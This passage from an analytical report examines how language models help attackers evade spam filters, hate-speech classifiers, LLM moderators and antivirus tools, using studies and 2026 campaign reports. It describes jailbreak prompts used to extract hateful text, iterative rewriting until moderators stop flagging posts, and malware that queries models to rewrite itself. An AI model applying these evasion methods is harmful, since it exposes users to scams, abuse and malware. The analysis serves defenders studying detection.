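| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's figure of 10.0% for the model-personalised emails is a percentage of the 3,310 sent. Its main comparison is between that figure and 3.9% for the two generic emails combined.

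The university had put the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders, so the click rates measure only persuasion. The study's only evidence about evasion is that 1 email in 3,949 was flagged.

Personalisation by a model probably came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it, so "almost triples the click rate" is probably too strong even as a measure of persuasion. The team could personalise emails only for people with some public information online, but most of the people who got generic emails had none, and the two groups behave differently. Among people with public information, the generic emails got click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much there was to find, or about 6% on average. The doubling is relative to that average, which is based on only about 33 clicks, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

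The models' emails were least effective on the people they had the most information about. Of the people with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked, compared with 12.1% of those with mid-length profiles and 6.3% of those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues looked at the text and found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from the specific details. People with a large public presence may also be warier because they get more unsolicited email, though click rates for the generic emails did not differ significantly by profile length.

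The university's regular staff training and its warning about the exercise probably held the click rates down, as did the team's use of fairly small models that it could run on its own hardware. On the other hand, every email came from a plausible academic sender, and unexpected invitations from strangers are normal at a university.

The personalised emails cost about $0.03 each, including the web searches. Czybik and colleagues' seven minutes of human work would cost $1.40 at $12 an hour, which is close to the wage in the rewording experiment. Dividing by the click rates gives the cost of one click. As before, the result depends on *a*, the cost of an identity:

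| Cost of the identity per email (a) | Cost per click, models | Cost per click, person |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.30 | $5.83 |
| $0.10 | $1.30 | $6.25 |
| $1 | $10.30 | $10.00 |
| $5 | $50.30 | $26.67 |

The models are about 19 times cheaper than a person when identities are free, but a person is cheaper once identities cost more than roughly a dollar per email. The reworded stories showed the opposite result, because here the models succeed less often than a person and waste more identities. An attacker with a short list of valuable targets has a similar reason to write by hand, since each failed email may use up a target.

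The human figure is uncertain. It comes from 99 emails by a single expert, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%. A senior security researcher also earns well over $12 an hour.

Other experiments have found a smaller gap between models and people. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, tested 101 people and got click rates of 12% for a control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% when a person helped the model. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 25 people, so each rate could be off by 20 points. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that people in a Brigham Young University study were more likely to fall for machine-written scams than for human-written ones.

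Whether a model can match an expert writer is therefore still unclear, and newer models may already have changed the answer. This question matters less for bulk campaigns. No criminal would pay an expert to spend seven minutes on each of 3,000 university employees, so the realistic alternative to a model-personalised email is a generic one.

### Kits on the criminal market

Criminals can also buy software advertised as doing all this for them. Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a $5,000 kit advertised on underground forums as a complete spam service with a built-in AI assistant. Its sellers guaranteed delivery to inboxes at Gmail, Outlook, Yahoo and Microsoft 365. Varonis, a security company that recommends AI-powered email protection against such tools, reported no test of that guarantee. emailexpert's *SpamGPT* adds that nobody has verified the price and there is little evidence of campaigns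 using the kit.

A newer kit, TheMailer, costs $6,000, according to Udinmwen's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar. It is advertised as rewording scam emails until spam filters let them through and removing signs that a machine wrote them. No independent test supports these claims either.

Advertisements for spam and phishing kits are evidence of what sellers think buyers want. They suggest that getting past filters has become a selling point in its own right, and that some spammers apparently worry that filters will recognise machine-written text. They are poor evidence that the kits work, because sellers have every reason to exaggerate and criminals who feel cheated are unlikely to go to the police.

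At $1.40 per email, $5,000 would pay a person to write about 3,600 tailored emails, so a kit makes sense mainly for someone who plans to send many more than that. Because the models cost so little to run, buyers must be paying mostly for convenience and help with sending the emails.

### Two campaigns from 2026

Some reports on real campaigns start from the victims, so they can partly fill the gap left by Barracuda's sample. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, from the security company Huntress, describes a criminal service that tricks people into approving an attacker's access on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page. In one wave, the service reached 344 of the organisations that Huntress protects, and no two of the phishing messages were identical.

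These messages evidently reached someone, but the report gives no evasion rate because it doesn't include the number that were blocked. Huntress counted almost fifteen times as many attacks of this type in the first four months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, but wording is only one possible cause of the increase. The attacks use no malware or fake login page, either of which a filter might detect, and the service sells them ready-made to people with few technical skills.

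According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), the lack of identical messages suggests that the attackers used generative AI. This is weak evidence on its own, because botnet templates already produced varied messages without a language model. But Microsoft also describes a campaign of this type in which attackers used generative AI to write targeted emails, so the inference is probably right.

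Varying the text made it useless to match one message against another, but the attacks still ran from a small number of hosting services. Huntress says it used what it knew about those services to disrupt the first wave. It advises defenders to pay more attention to who signed in, from where, and what changed afterwards.

Some evasion needs no language model. In September, Microsoft (2026) reported on a phishing campaign that offered business loans and put invisible characters inside words like "funding". The characters break the word into fragments for a simple filter but don't change how it looks to a reader. Microsoft had described a version of this trick in *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. The senders probably got the idea of using these particular characters from research on attacks against AI assistants, which had made the characters well known.

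Microsoft's rule for spotting these characters matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million later that month. It dropped to almost nothing every weekend, as one would expect from a campaign sent in bulk on a schedule.

But Microsoft says its filter flagged over 99% of the messages through checks that did not depend on noticing the characters, including the reputation of senders and links. Up to about 23,000 messages on the busiest day could still have got past those checks. The characters were also a good warning sign, because legitimate mail hardly ever contains them. The first version of the rule produced some false positives, all from messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales. The letter-disguising trick that spammers used against Hotmail in 2003 had also become a warning sign.

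This looks like the reverse of the Teesside test, in which Outlook let nearly everything through. The products differ, and Microsoft is reporting on its own, but the difference in results is probably due more to volume. On February 9 the campaign used 148 finance-themed domains, some of which sent more than 20,000 messages that day. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the mail came from a single block of network addresses. A test with 63 emails doesn't produce such patterns, and neither does a fraudster writing to a few finance chiefs. Small tests may therefore be a fair guide to targeted phishing but badly overstate how much bulk spam gets through.

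This campaign exploited a weakness in sender reputation by sending most of its mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. The messages therefore came from servers with a good reputation, and their links pointed to the service's own domains. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation gives such messages the same verdict with or without the hidden characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. The senders largely stopped using hidden characters after May 15 but continued the campaign.

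## Hate speech, harassment and propaganda on online platforms

Microsoft's filter detected the loan campaign mostly by its senders, links and volume. A hateful comment often has no link and may come from an ordinary account, so social platforms rely more on classifiers that analyze wording. Most were trained on human-written posts and may be less accurate on text from a language model.

### Words that stand in for meaning

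A hate speech classifier works best on posts that resemble its training data. A language model may reword an insult in longer or less familiar sentences, leaving the classifier with few features it recognizes, much like the Bayesian filter that had never seen the Waledac botnet's vocabulary. The classifier can also wrongly flag harmless posts that contain words common in abuse.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, examined which words most influenced three hate speech detectors. Many of the top words were names of groups, such as "gay" and "lesbian". Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and found that relying on such words can produce many false positives. In one test, Google's comment-scoring tool Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, some of which were praise.

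Becker and colleagues had chosen the threshold that gave each detector its best overall score, and the problem went away when they used the original study's thresholds instead. A threshold that looks best on average can therefore still work very badly for one group.

### Detectors on machine-written hate speech

Shen and colleagues had six language models write short texts about 34 groups, defined by characteristics such as race, religion and disability. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four small open-weight models. Some requests included a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Requests with a jailbreak produced about 91% of the hateful texts. Team members labelled everything by hand. After dropping refusals, they had 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

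They ran eight detectors on the texts and scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that are flagged).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated this score separately for the hateful and harmless texts, then averaged the two. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the four best detectors. The others, two versions of Detoxify plus HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, scored between 0.730 and 0.785 overall.

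| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 only | GPT-4 only | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Meta's LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

The detectors generally did better on machine-written text than on people's posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The models wrote their texts in response to simple requests about a named group, so the texts were probably more explicit than much of what people post. The results still don't support the idea that detectors trained on human posts generally fail on text from a model.

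All eight detectors scored lower on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5, and Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer models. That conclusion looks wrong for Perspective. Its F1 scores and its accuracy on harmless texts imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's. Its score fell because it wrongly flagged more of the harmless texts, on which its accuracy dropped from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4.

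The likely cause is swearing, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. The jailbreaks may partly explain this, since Becker and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models swear even in text that isn't hateful. The published figures don't allow the same calculation for the other detectors. Two models from one company, both now old, are also weak evidence of a trend.

When Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment, the detectors' scores were broadly similar, but the models had changed. The jailbreaks no longer got any hateful text out of GPT-4, and they didn't work on two newer OpenAI models either. Mistral-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, wrote hateful text in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts, more than any other model. One willing model is enough for a hate campaign, so the refusals of the others protect platforms less than they might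 seem to. (Another model did the labelling this time, and it agreed with people on about 88% of a sample of 900 texts.)

### Evaders who keep trying

Shen and colleagues also simulated campaigns in which someone tried to evade the detectors, which none of the tests above involved. They took 120 hateful texts that Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all caught, and ran five automated attacks that altered each text until the detector no longer flagged it. One attack used a small language model to reword the whole text. The team then checked samples by hand to see whether the altered texts were still hateful towards the same group.

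| Attack | Passed the detector | Still hateful, in the sample | Passed and still hateful (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful attack | 97% to 98% | 73% to 93% | 71% to 90% |
| Rewording by a language model | 82% to 94% | 35% to 44% | 29% to 42% |

The ranges cover the three detectors, and the last column is the product of the other two. The headline figure of about 97% is therefore too high as a measure of harm, and the language model did much worse than its evasion rate suggests. Becker and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training made it soften the texts. The model was also a small one from 2022, so newer models may preserve more of the meaning.

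However, the language model needed only 11 to 19 queries per text, compared with more than 200 for the most successful attack. Similarly, Llama needed only a few tries to fool a film-review classifier, while older programs needed thousands.

Becker and colleagues found that the original success rates were slightly inflated. Six of the 120 texts passed the Moderation detector without any changes, because the original team had used one threshold to pick the texts and another to judge the attacks. On a fresh sample, success rates were about six percentage points lower. Attacks succeeded about five percentage points less often on average against OpenAI's newer moderation model, but even the least successful attack got 67% of the fresh texts past it.

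These attackers, too, received a score after every query. In a more realistic test, Shen and colleagues had the attacker practise on an imitation of the detector and make one attempt on the real one. The success rate fell to between 21% and 50%. Building the imitation still took many queries to the real detector, and the researchers suggest that defenders watch for large numbers of similar requests.

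Platforms have begun to replace these small classifiers with general language models, which should be better at recognising meaning. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models as moderators of Chinese-language posts. A language model rewrote harmful posts over twelve rounds, using the moderator's responses as feedback. A rewrite succeeded only if it passed both the moderator and a separate check that readers could still recognise the harmful meaning.

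On average, 80.3% of the rewrites got past seven leading models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, each missing about 73%, and GLM 5.1 did worst, missing 88.8%. Six small models missed 91.2% on average. Three of those had extra training on real moderation data, which made little difference. Retraining helped more with email, where it recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the email training data included machine-reworded messages and the evader didn't get to respond to the retrained filters.

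For the seven leading models, the evasion rate was lowest for abusive posts, at 62.5%, and highest for pornography, at 91.7%, followed by gambling and fraud at 89.8%. Abuse may be harder to disguise because it has to hurt the reader, whereas someone looking for pornography or a place to gamble may be willing to work out a hint.

Jian and colleagues started from 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. This material was unusually difficult, and the moderators in the test judged only the text, without account history, so the 80.3% doesn't estimate how much harmful content gets through on a real platform. Jian and colleagues also didn't measure false positives, so it's unclear whether the models with lower evasion rates understood the posts better or were just stricter.

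### Repairing a classifier from the inside

Retraining a classifier is the usual response to a new kind of evasion, but it always happens after the evasion has appeared. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, instead tried to find the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits and switch them off. These parts are attention heads, small components that determine how much weight the model gives each word when it interprets the others. They studied two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each.

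The researchers trained two versions of each of two classifiers, one on human-written comments and the other on machine-written statements about minority groups. They then attacked all four versions with full access to their internal workings, which an outsider wouldn't have. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 78–86% to nearly zero, but the near-zero figures overstate the damage because they cover only texts on which the attack worked. It worked on 33% to 69% of the texts it was tried on.

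On those texts, switching off the most exploited head brought accuracy back up to about 51% and 71% for the classifiers trained on human comments, but only to about 24% for those trained on machine-written text. The next table compares switching off two heads with retraining on altered examples. It shows accuracy on attacked texts, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

| Classifier and training text | Two heads switched off | Retrained on altered examples |
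|---|---|---|
| BERT, human-written | 66% (95%) | 66% (89%) |
| RoBERTa, human-written | 73% (94%) | 59% (84%) |
| BERT, machine-written | 29% (81%) | 45% (83%) |
| RoBERTa, machine-written | 30% (86%) | 59% (86%) |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how many attention heads the classifiers relied on. Those trained on human comments relied heavily on one, while the others used many, so removing one or two helped the others less. For machine-written text, retraining was clearly the better option.

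The good results on human comments came from a set in which only 583 of the 7,400 attacked comments were toxic. The attack succeeded on 5,026 comments against BERT and 2,415 against RoBERTa, so at least 88% and 76% of the successes, respectively, must have been harmless comments made to look toxic. Someone evading a filter does the opposite and makes toxic comments look harmless. The repair switches off the attention heads that the attack exploited, but those heads detect toxicity, so the classifier becomes less likely to call anything toxic. This corrects many false alarms and does little harm to accuracy when 92% of comments are harmless. But when Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested RoBERTa on a set in which 90% of comments were toxic, the repair lowered its accuracy by 37 points. An operator who used the repair to prevent evasion could easily make the filter worse at catching toxic comments.

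The repair also worked unevenly across groups. With BERT and human-written comments, it raised accuracy by 67 points overall, but by only 50 points on comments mentioning Black people and 58 on those mentioning white people. On machine-written statements, the gains ranged from about 10 points for statements about Chinese people to 43 for those about Native Americans. The most extreme figures, such as a gain of 100 points for learning disabilities, are unreliable because they come from groups with fewer than 30 examples. A platform that checked only the average could still leave some groups much less protected than others.

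More reassuringly for defenders, at most 15% of the texts altered to fool BERT or RoBERTa also fooled Llama Guard 2, a much larger moderation model from Meta. Wittel and Wu similarly found in 2004 that padding which beat one spam filter failed completely against another.

### Filters or audiences

Propaganda differs from hate speech and harassment because a political opinion doesn't usually break a platform's rules, whether a person or a model wrote it. Platforms mostly act against the deception behind propaganda, such as networks of fake accounts, so a filter that checks wording may have little to catch.

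Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using language models for research, translation and writing. The groups asked Google's models for articles and other material, but Google had not found this material in circulation and saw no breakthrough in what the campaigns could do. Filters may have removed the material, nobody may have posted it, or Google may have missed it. Google did find videos from a pro-Russian campaign that appeared to use cloned voices of real journalists. The campaign had already been impersonating journalists in other ways for years.

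In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns in more detail. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. The articles did better, since one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators reached that audience by persuading an editor, without having to get past a moderation filter.

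The Russian campaign ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Local staff wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of these fakes circulated so widely that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted them. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on a scale of how far an operation spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

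The campaign shows that AI-assisted propaganda can reach people, but much of its reach probably came from the staff and the plausible front. OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A third campaign, also Russian, used OpenAI's models to write social media posts promoting a fake think tank, but not to write the think tank's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

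Simpler campaigns have mostly failed to find an audience. One from China falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put it in Category 1, for campaigns that stay on one platform and don't spread beyond their initial audience. Most of its posts got little or no visible response. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) likewise found no meaningful spread from an attempt to stir up opposition to American data centres.

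OpenAI found that many of the comments its models had written for an operation it named Sneer Review were live on TikTok and X, and some on Reddit and Facebook, so filters evidently hadn't stopped them. If most comments already get through, better evasion can't add much. Raising the share that passes from 90% to 100%, for example, would increase a campaign's reach by only a ninth. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns at OpenAI, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution, which is the main challenge.

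This evidence suggests that public indifference limited the campaigns more than filters did, but there are two reasons for caution. Platforms can leave a post up and show it to hardly anyone, so their ranking systems may explain some of the apparent indifference. OpenAI is also best placed to find campaigns that use its own models, so a careful operator with an open-weight model might never appear in its reports and might be better at reaching people.

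Harassment, unlike propaganda, doesn't need an audience beyond its target. A threat that gets no likes still does harm if the target reads it, so evading filters matters more here, and volume can be harmful in itself. Shen and colleagues mention bots running GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the extremist 4chan board /pol/, that wrote 15,000 posts in a day, around 10% of the total. The site had very little moderation, so the example isn't evidence about evading filters, but it gives an idea of how much one person can post.

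### What enforcement figures leave out

Large platforms regularly publish how many posts they removed and the share they found before a user reported them, often called the proactive rate. Neither number measures how much they missed. In the following invented example, a language model helps abusers post twice as much and lowers the classifier's catch rate from 90% to 60%. Users report 5% of the posts the classifier misses, and the platform removes all the posts they report.

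| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Caught by the classifier | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Removed after a user's report | 50 | 400 |
| Total removed | 9,050 | 12,400 |
| Proactive rate | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| Still online | 950 | 7,600 |

Eight times as many hateful posts stay up, but removals rise by 37% and the proactive rate barely changes, so a platform could present this as a record year for enforcement. Removals can also fall for reasons unrelated to evasion. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would wait for user reports before acting on less serious violations, so its counts from before and after that change aren't comparable.

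A better measure is prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. Meta has estimated it by having people label a random sample of views, which can include posts that the classifier missed. The same method would fix Barracuda's count of machine-written spam. But prevalence wouldn't show whether a language model had written the posts or helped them get past the classifier. Reviewers would also need to know who or what wrote each missed post, which they usually can't tell from the text.

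User reports catch only some of the posts that moderation misses. All 5,002 posts in Jian and colleagues' collection had escaped moderation and were found because somebody reported them. Members of private groups who agree with the abuse, or customers who want what an illegal advertisement is selling, have little reason to report anything.

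## Malicious code and antivirus tools

Protection against malware depends almost entirely on automated tools because few people can tell that a program on their computer is stealing passwords, whereas users can report an abusive post. But antivirus tools have an advantage over content moderation because they can run a suspicious program and monitor what it does.

### Inspecting a file and watching a program

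Static detection inspects a file without running it. An antivirus tool may compare the file with signatures of known malware, or pass features of its code to a classifier. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, on the user's computer or in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can't do harm. Warning signs include quickly encrypting many files and switching off security software.

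Rewriting code changes the static evidence far more than the behavioural evidence. Two programs can do the same job with very different code. But ransomware, however it is written, has to encrypt the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them.

Static detection still matters because it is fast and can stop a program before it runs, whereas behavioural detection may act only after some damage is done. Suppose static checks catch 90% of malware and behavioural checks catch 90% of the rest, so 1% gets through. If rewriting the malware lowers the static figure to 75% and leaves the behavioural one unchanged, 2.5% gets through. That total is still small, but it is two and a half times as large, and the share of malicious programs that get to run rises from 10% to 25%.

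Malware authors were disguising code automatically long before language models. By the early 1990s some viruses changed their appearance each time they copied themselves, and later ones rewrote more of their own code. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on training detectors with artificially generated malware, reviews more recent methods, including software that learns by trial and error which changes get a file past a detector. Other tools had therefore already automated some of the work that a language model saves here.

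### Detection before and after rewriting

One of the first large tests came in December 2024 from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* describes a system that used a language model to rewrite malicious JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The widely quoted evasion rate of 88%, which appears in the headline of Lakshmanan (2024), *AI Could Generate 10,000 Malware Variants, Evading Detection in 88% of Case*, is for Unit 42's own classifier. The system was built to beat that classifier, so the rate isn't an estimate for antivirus products in general.

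Unit 42 argued that models struggled to write malware from scratch but could easily rewrite existing malware. The first claim is now out of date. Rewriting malware with a model might have an advantage over older disguising tools, because defenders know those tools well and can recognise their traces, whereas a model's changes look more like code a programmer would write.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) used an open-weight model to produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs from their source code. The researchers submitted the variants to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag it, and to a similar service called Hybrid Analysis. Fewer engines flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases (72.7%).

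The 72.7% figure includes variants that most engines still caught, so it is not an evasion rate. The average drop in detection is more informative. On VirusTotal, it was 31% for one simple program and 10% to 15% for three more complex ones, relative to each program's original detection rate. If 60 of 70 engines flagged an original, for example, a drop of 10% to 15% would leave 51 to 54 engines flagging the variant. Most people with a working antivirus product would still be protected, though an attacker who knew which product a victim used could look for a variant that it missed.

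The variants did much better against a single machine-learning classifier than against the antivirus engines. For particular programs, they fooled the classifier up to 91% of the time, although the researchers hadn't targeted it. That was the best of several results, so the typical rate was lower. Similarly, in email, an academic classifier was easier to fool than a commercial filter that had more information to use.

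*SecRL-Prune* (2026), which is mainly about compressing code-writing models so that they need less computing power, found a larger drop in a smaller test. The compressed models each rewrote three malicious programs once. For one of the programs, detections on VirusTotal fell from 28 of 63 engines to 12 with one model and 9 with another. More than half of the engines had missed the original, so this program was already hard to detect, and a single program can't support a general rate. The result does suggest that this kind of rewriting doesn't need a large or expensive model.

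The drops are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, as *LLMalMorph* acknowledges, the engines on both scanning websites rely mainly on signatures and static analysis. Rewriting affects these checks most, and a full antivirus product on someone's computer could still catch the program when it ran. Second, engines can recognise a well-known file by its exact fingerprint, which any change breaks, so some of the drop may come simply from the file being new. To measure what the language model contributed, researchers would need to compare its variants with copies altered trivially or by an older tool.

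### Code has to keep working

One wrong line can stop a program from starting, whereas a reworded email can still work with a clumsy sentence. In the *LLMalMorph* study, a researcher with malware expertise had to fix errors by hand before some variants would compile into programs a computer could run. The team then checked the harder-to-detect variants of four programs and found that at least 66% still did what the original did. The changes had therefore broken up to a third of these variants.

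In the cost formula used for reworded stories, this raises *c*, the cost of each attempt, by adding skilled labour, and lowers *p*, the chance of success. If the 66% held for all ten programs, about 48% of the variants would have been both harder to detect and still working. This definition of success is generous, since it counts a working variant even if only one fewer antivirus engine detected it.

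Coding models have improved greatly since that study. They can now run a program, read the error messages and correct their own mistakes, which has probably removed much of the debugging work. Checking that malware still works is also easier to automate than checking that a scam email still persuades, because running the program on a test machine gives a clear pass or fail.

### What retraining recovered

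Unit 42 used its rewritten JavaScript to improve its own detector, and reported 10% better detection of malicious JavaScript in the wild. This evidence is useful because it concerns real malware, but Unit 42 has an interest in reporting good results for its own product. A detector can also always catch more malware by blocking more harmless code.

Most of the academic evidence is about Android apps. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) used language models to alter malicious samples until three machine-learning detectors no longer flagged them. The researchers then added just 200 of the altered samples, correctly labelled as malicious, to the training data. Retraining consistently made the detectors more robust to the same attack.

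A later paper, *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026), used a language model to rewrite malware in the training data in advance of any attack. Its detectors looked at the function call graph, a map of which parts of a program use which others. They were brittle against rewritten variants, even though such a map might be expected to survive rewriting better than the code itself. Training on rewritten examples improved robustness by up to 10% over simpler ways of varying the training data, including against a direct attack by a language model. Most of the benefit came from a limited number of rewrites, which matters because larger collections take more work to rewrite.

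So detectors recovered somewhat in all three cases. But "up to 10%" is a best case, and it measures an advantage over other kinds of training, so it doesn't show how close the detectors came to their original accuracy. *Phantomware* notes that only a few studies have tested generated malware as training data for defence. A harder test would let the attacker adapt to the retrained detector, as spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

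### Malware that uses a language model

Laboratory tests measure what rewriting could do. The fullest public record of what attackers have actually tried is a series of reports from Google, which can see both malware and some of the requests people send to its Gemini models.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, a program that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code, probably to escape static signatures. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite all of its code every hour. If that had worked, a signature for any one rewrite would have been out of date almost at once. But the malware was unfinished. Its author had disabled the step that replaced the old code with the new, and it had no demonstrated ability to compromise a device. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

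The design was also weaker than older self-altering viruses in one respect, because every copy depended on an outside company to rewrite its code. Repeatedly contacting a language model also produces network traffic that behavioural tools can detect, although plenty of legitimate software now produces similar traffic.

The same report covered PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The malware queried an open-weight model for commands while running, so the commands weren't in the file for a static scanner to find. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Whether this helped the malware get past any antivirus tool is unknown.

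The February 2026 report added HONESTCUE, which obtained part of its code from Gemini at run time. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought its developer wanted to undermine both static analysis and network traffic monitoring. The developer was probably one person or a small group still testing an idea. A single account had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, perhaps to find out which engines detected them. VirusTotal can give an evader much more detailed feedback than a spam filter does, but it also shares submissions with security companies, so submitting malware can expose it. Google had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experiments of this kind.

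By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found that two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contained large amounts of harmless filler code that a language model had probably written. The filler was apparently meant to make the malicious code harder to spot. Spammers had padded their messages with ordinary words for the same reason more than twenty years earlier.

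| Malware | Google's report | What the language model did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Rewrote the program's own code | Unfinished |
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Supplied commands while the program ran | Used against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Supplied part of the code while the program ran | Probably a proof of concept |
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | May 2026 | Wrote filler code in advance | Used against Ukrainian organisations |

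The more ambitious attempts at self-rewriting remained experiments. The filler code was simpler because the attackers needed the model only once, before the attack, and the finished program did not depend on it.

The filler was also fairly easy to recognise. Comments in CANFAIL's source code explained that certain blocks were unused, and LONGSTREAM needlessly checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. A more careful attacker would have removed these signs. Google published no detection rates for either family, so it is unknown whether the filler helped them evade detection.

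### A disguised attachment that Microsoft blocked

A case Microsoft described in September 2025 shows more clearly which signals can still be detected when malicious code is disguised. On August 18, its researchers detected a phishing campaign aimed mainly at US organisations and sent from a small business's hijacked email account. The attached file looked like a document but sent anyone who opened it to a website that would very likely have asked for their password. The file's code was full of irrelevant business language that concealed what it did.

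Microsoft's email filter blocked the campaign, partly because of signals outside the code. The messages had an unusual pattern of senders and recipients, and the attachment led to a web domain with known links to phishing. An automated visit to the site detected suspicious tracking of visitors. The filter also took into account the attachment's misleading name and the disguised code, and it could block the campaign without identifying who or what had written the code.

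Microsoft's AI assistant for security analysts judged that a language model had probably written the disguised code, because it was wordy, over-complicated and full of generic comments. Microsoft suggests that such traits can serve as new detection signals. They would be useful alongside other signals, but blocking code just because it looks machine-made would risk many false positives, as would blocking reworded text for the same reason.

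Microsoft says only that a model was likely involved, and its evidence is another model's assessment. The campaign was also small, and Microsoft learned of it because its filter caught the emails. A company is less likely to write a blog post about similar attachments that got through. A more careful sender could have removed one of the stronger signals by buying a new domain with no record of phishing.

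### How much reaches real computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from customers' computers to find out how common AI-enabled malware is outside the laboratory. Only 12 of the samples turned up, and the company's products raised an alert for every one.

Most of the other 393 were demonstrations by researchers, samples companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that existing behavioural detection works as well as before.

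The 12 samples are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. Seven were versions of one ransomware family, FunkSec, which several research teams believe was written partly with a language model. Another was included only because it arrived with AI-themed bait. Even if all 12 had been independent cases, catching every one would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. The collection was also limited to malware that somebody had already identified, just as Barracuda's sample was limited to detected spam.

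The records from customers' computers also end in June 2025, the month Google first identified PROMPTFLUX, so they can't show how well the same products would have done against the malware of 2026.

Still, the FunkSec samples show how easily attackers can produce variants. FunkSec's developers compiled seven versions in six days, a pace that Unit 42 attributes to help from a language model. Defenders who relied on exact signatures would have needed a new one for each version. Unit 42's sandbox classified all seven as malware, probably because they did much the same things when run, such as disabling Windows' built-in antivirus and deleting backup copies of files.

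The most widespread sample was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. Static detection didn't flag it at first because it had a valid-looking digital signature, a certificate that identifies a program's publisher. It was caught partly because hardly anyone else in each organisation had software from that publisher. The certificate helped the app get past filters, as a good sending reputation helps spam. The issuer has since revoked it, so an attacker who wants to repeat the trick needs another certificate, which a language model can't produce.

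### Text aimed at AI scanners

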